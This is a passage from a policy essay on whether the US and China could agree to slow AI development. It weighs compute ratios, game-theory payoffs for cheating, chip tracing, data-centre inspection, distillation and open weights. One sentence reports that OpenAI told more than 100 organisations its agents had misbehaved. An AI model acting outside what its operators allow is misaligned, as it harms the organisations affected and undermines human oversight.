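3. An American company could therefore give up some of its lead and still match a Chinese rival's speed using a fraction of its computers. At equal capability the fraction would be about two-sevenths.
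4. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

Parrack extends the last step with an example in which China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China put half a unit into research and the Americans matched it, the Americans would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that American companies spend half a unit in total. If three of them each spent half a unit, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

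Other estimates are lower than Parrack's nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of the computing capacity it compared at 77 per cent and China's at 12, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the ratio at roughly seven to one in November 2026. At seven to one, the 17 in Parrack's example would fall to 13, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

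Slowing down might also set American companies back less than it seems. Parrack points out that OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. A steadier pace could avoid some of those delays. It would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, Parrack argues, China could take much of their lead overnight.

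One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not. An American company's 3.5-fold advantage over one Chinese developer would disappear if four developers of that size merged their computers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues more generally that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals, and that China already has enough chips to match the largest American training runs.

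The better reply is that pooling will get harder, since CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Another reply, based on Parrack's figures, is that each leading American company could supposedly match half of China's computing power with a small fraction of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.5-fold advantage. If the fraction were a quarter, the company would have twice as much computing power as all of China, and its Chinese counterpart would have more than half of the Chinese total. That seems unlikely with at least eight serious developers in China, unless the two figures count different things.

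The second objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reported orders from Chinese companies for more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, enough to make their models competitive, although the American treasury secretary said in November that they were ordering few. The reply is that slowing research doesn't weaken the controls, which could fail just as easily in a race. But a country that has used up its lead in models would have less of an advantage left if the controls failed.

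Parrack's remaining objection is that the Americans might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. Their computing power gives them a way to catch up. If China got three months ahead, an American company that then did research 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. This works only while progress is fairly steady. If the leader were using AI to speed up its research, the company behind might never reach 1.9 times the leader's speed, because its own AI would be worse at research.

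### Why a freeze would suit China less

Plan A's "enforced tie" would make the two countries equal only in the quality of their models. If both stopped improving their models tomorrow and China's were just as good, the United States could still put about nine AI workers on any task for every Chinese one. Officials in Beijing ought to worry about this ratio, which Parrack finds reassuring.

A freeze on data centres would also preserve the ratio. Equal additions would be better for China. If each country added as much computing power as China has now, the ratio would fall from 9:1 to 5:1. Equal additions of electricity would help China less, because Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work.

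The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu would prefer a cap on the size of each training run to a rule that stopped every company from buying more computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A ban on buying more would make that gap permanent, while a cap would remove Anthropic's main advantage over them, which is its ability to do larger training runs.

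Plan A acknowledges that equal models would not be enough to keep the United States and China in balance. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year with the help of AI while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown ninefold relative to China's and could "easily crush its rival". Plan A would therefore confine this kind of growth to special zones that both countries monitor, so inspections would have to cover far more than AI companies.

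### When cheating pays

A country that signs the agreement still has to decide whether to comply. The payoffs in the following illustration are invented, and a higher number is better for the country that receives it.

| | The other country slows down | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 1 |

Suppose that two countries each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. Without inspections, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Now suppose that they agree to slow down but one cheats, and that the other detects the cheating with probability *p* and goes back to racing. The cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, or 4 − 3*p* on average. Keeping the deal would give it 3, so a country gains nothing on average by cheating if *p* is at least one-third.

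That is a fairly low requirement, and it depends a lot on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If AI could soon improve itself very quickly, the winner might gain far more. With a payoff of 7 instead of 4, a country that cheats gets 7 − 6*p* on average, and inspectors need at least a two-thirds chance of catching it. So the people most worried about an intelligence explosion have the most reason to want a deal, and they also need the best inspectors to make it hold.

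The compute ratio can be included in the same calculation. If China valued mutual slowing at only 2, because it would remain second, and the other payoffs stayed the same, the required chance of detection would rise from one-third to two-thirds. With the original payoffs, if Salib's threat of throttling made mutual racing worth 0 to China instead of 1, the required chance would fall from one-third to a quarter.

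The calculations don't account for how long it takes to detect cheating. They assume the other country finds out early enough to resume racing on equal terms, which it could not do if inspectors found a secret project only after it had succeeded.

### What inspectors could check in China

Large data centres are the easiest to find. Wenger notes that sites using a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, and thinks they would be easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as independent verification, which is useful because public information about the sites is often incomplete. American analysts can examine Chinese sites this way without asking permission. A picture or a power reading can show that a site is busy, but not whether Alibaba is serving customers there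 or training a new model.

Chips are small enough to hide, but few factories can make them, so Plan A relies on tracing them through the records of designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. Plan A estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China had a ninth of America's computing power and hid the untraced 1.5 per cent of its own, the hidden part would equal about one six-hundredth of America's. Plan A estimates that China would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion with that much computing power.

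The estimate that China could hide 1.5 per cent of its computing power may be too low. Nvidia's records don't show where every chip ended up, because some were smuggled. Huawei's records would help only if Beijing handed over accurate ones. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the countries that host those chips would have to take part. If China hid 10 per cent instead, its secret projects would have nearly seven times as much computing power.

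MIRI's treaty would give each country 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. In China the rule would apply to universities, hospitals and local governments as well as the eight main developers. Owners would have to move the chips to declared sites, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. They could keep smaller groups unmonitored. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

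Inspectors working inside a company could see activity that outsiders can't. Such inspection is the part of an agreement that most resembles the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, except that the inspectors would be foreign. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their computers, including its purpose and the hours it used, and that auditors verify the totals. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. In a blog version of the proposal, they estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of a company's computing power would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If the 6 per cent is a share of the company's total computing power, a developer that reported using 15 per cent for this research could be using 21 per cent.

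An agreement that included Chinese companies would raise problems that one among American companies wouldn't. An American auditor at DeepSeek would see trade secrets, and the Ministry of State Security would presumably regard that person as a spy. OpenAI would have the same worry about a Chinese auditor. Plan A proposes monitoring equipment that would show both sides what a data centre is doing, with human inspectors checking that nobody has tampered with it. Astral Codex Ten says this technology would take one to two years to get ready. The initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, which is little compared with the cost of the data centres it would monitor.

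### Algorithms and distillation

A cap on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability with a ninth of the computation after two years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself. A discovery of that size by a Chinese or American developer would make every limit in the treaty too high at once, and inspectors could not detect it by counting chips.

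The treaty bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Its drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough that interviews and whistleblower protections could help enforce the ban. That seems optimistic for China, where at least one DeepSeek employee already writes with the censors in mind. Plan A would instead let research continue and require companies to disclose it. Inspectors would have fewer prohibitions to enforce, but the plan would still rely on companies not to hide their best ideas.

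Distillation is hard to detect from the Chinese side. A developer can collect Claude's answers through ordinary-looking accounts and save them as plain text. The treaty's inspectors would examine the data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, so they might recognise a large collection of answers from American models, but they would miss smaller runs. Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to notice the questions as they arrive.

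### Open weights

Open weights make an agreement harder to enforce, because it can bind a developer but not everyone who has downloaded its models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models, open and closed, had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using the open models but limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. Even that limit would be difficult to enforce, because sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without monitoring, could reach it in about ten weeks at full speed.

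Plan A would stop companies from publishing the weights of frontier models in future. It warns that a secret project could use such a model to do its research. In its scenario, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence, so a stolen or downloaded model would give the project a large head start. Plan A also notes that biological weapons are much easier to use than to defend against.

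The ban on open release might hurt Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek more than a limit on training, because open release is how they win customers abroad. They could still sell access to their models, and DeepSeek has already written rules for withholding its most capable weights. The ban may be negotiable, since one of Plan A's writers said in reply to the critique that the plan would still work "OK" without it.

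The weeks before an agreement would also be risky, because a developer that expected a ban would have good reason to release its best model first. Any weights published before the signing would remain available afterwards. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on a temporary halt to releases before they discussed anything else. Wenger's cap avoids this problem only because it does not cover open weights, so people could still copy a dangerous model into existing data centres as often as they liked.

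### The case against a deal in Washington

An American can oppose a deal without assuming that China would cheat. The United States is ahead, its advantage in computing power may soon matter more than its advantage in models, and a deal would give up both advantages in exchange for promises. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States should first defend its lead in computing power, and would then have the best chance of engaging China on safety. On this view, the United States should negotiate after its lead has grown.

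The main objection to relying on the American lead is that it isn't long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, which the Americans can't manage alone with a lead of months. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in a year can reasonably prefer to rely on the lead, but someone who expects it to take ten years needs China's cooperation, however good the export controls are. Most of the disagreement about a deal comes from different estimates of how long alignment will take, and nobody has a reliable way of estimating this.

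Lifland favors pausing AI research in America as soon as possible, partly to show China that the Americans are serious, and then negotiating. If Beijing refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. So far, the companies have offered only a weak signal that they are serious. Lifland estimates from his model that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two months.

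*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also warns that if chips accumulate during a pause, AI progress could be faster and more dangerous when it ends. Wenger's cap would limit this stockpile, while Plan A would let it grow to support safety research and rely on the threat of destruction to deter misuse. This makes the plan's odd arrangement with Canada and Mongolia important to an American negotiator.

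### The case against a deal in Beijing

A Chinese official could object that agreements between a stronger and a weaker power tend to favor the stronger one. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single anonymous remark in an opinion piece, but it is consistent with what Chinese commentators said publicly about Amodei's essay.

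The remark is unfair as history, since the Soviet Union had much bigger problems than arms control, and an unlimited arms race would not have solved them. It has more force as a warning about American promises, because the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, as Astral Codex Ten observes, and the United States was the one that left. China would be giving up years of work on its own chips and models for a deal that the next American president might abandon.

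China may also doubt that it is losing. The critique of Plan A lists technologies in which China leads, including batteries, industrial robots, power plants and electricity, as reasons to doubt that a rising and confident country would accept such an intrusive deal to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect. One of the plan's writers conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it failed to see how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. The United States would then have more reason to sign, because the country that is falling behind usually wants a deal most.

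So the two governments might never want a deal at the same time. Salib's threat is meant to overcome this, but it would work only if throttling hurt China badly and Washington were willing to stop. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as divided between bargaining over its technology controls and enforcing them strictly. Salib's plan would need strict enforcement first, to make relief worth having, and then a bargain, which Amodei's stance on export controls seems to rule out.

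The two governments can find out whether inspections can work before deciding whether to slow AI development. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that both countries would have them ready if they later decided to slow down. Chinese developers could take part without promising to slow their training. For example, Alibaba and an American company could each let foreign auditors check the logs of one data centre that does no secret work.
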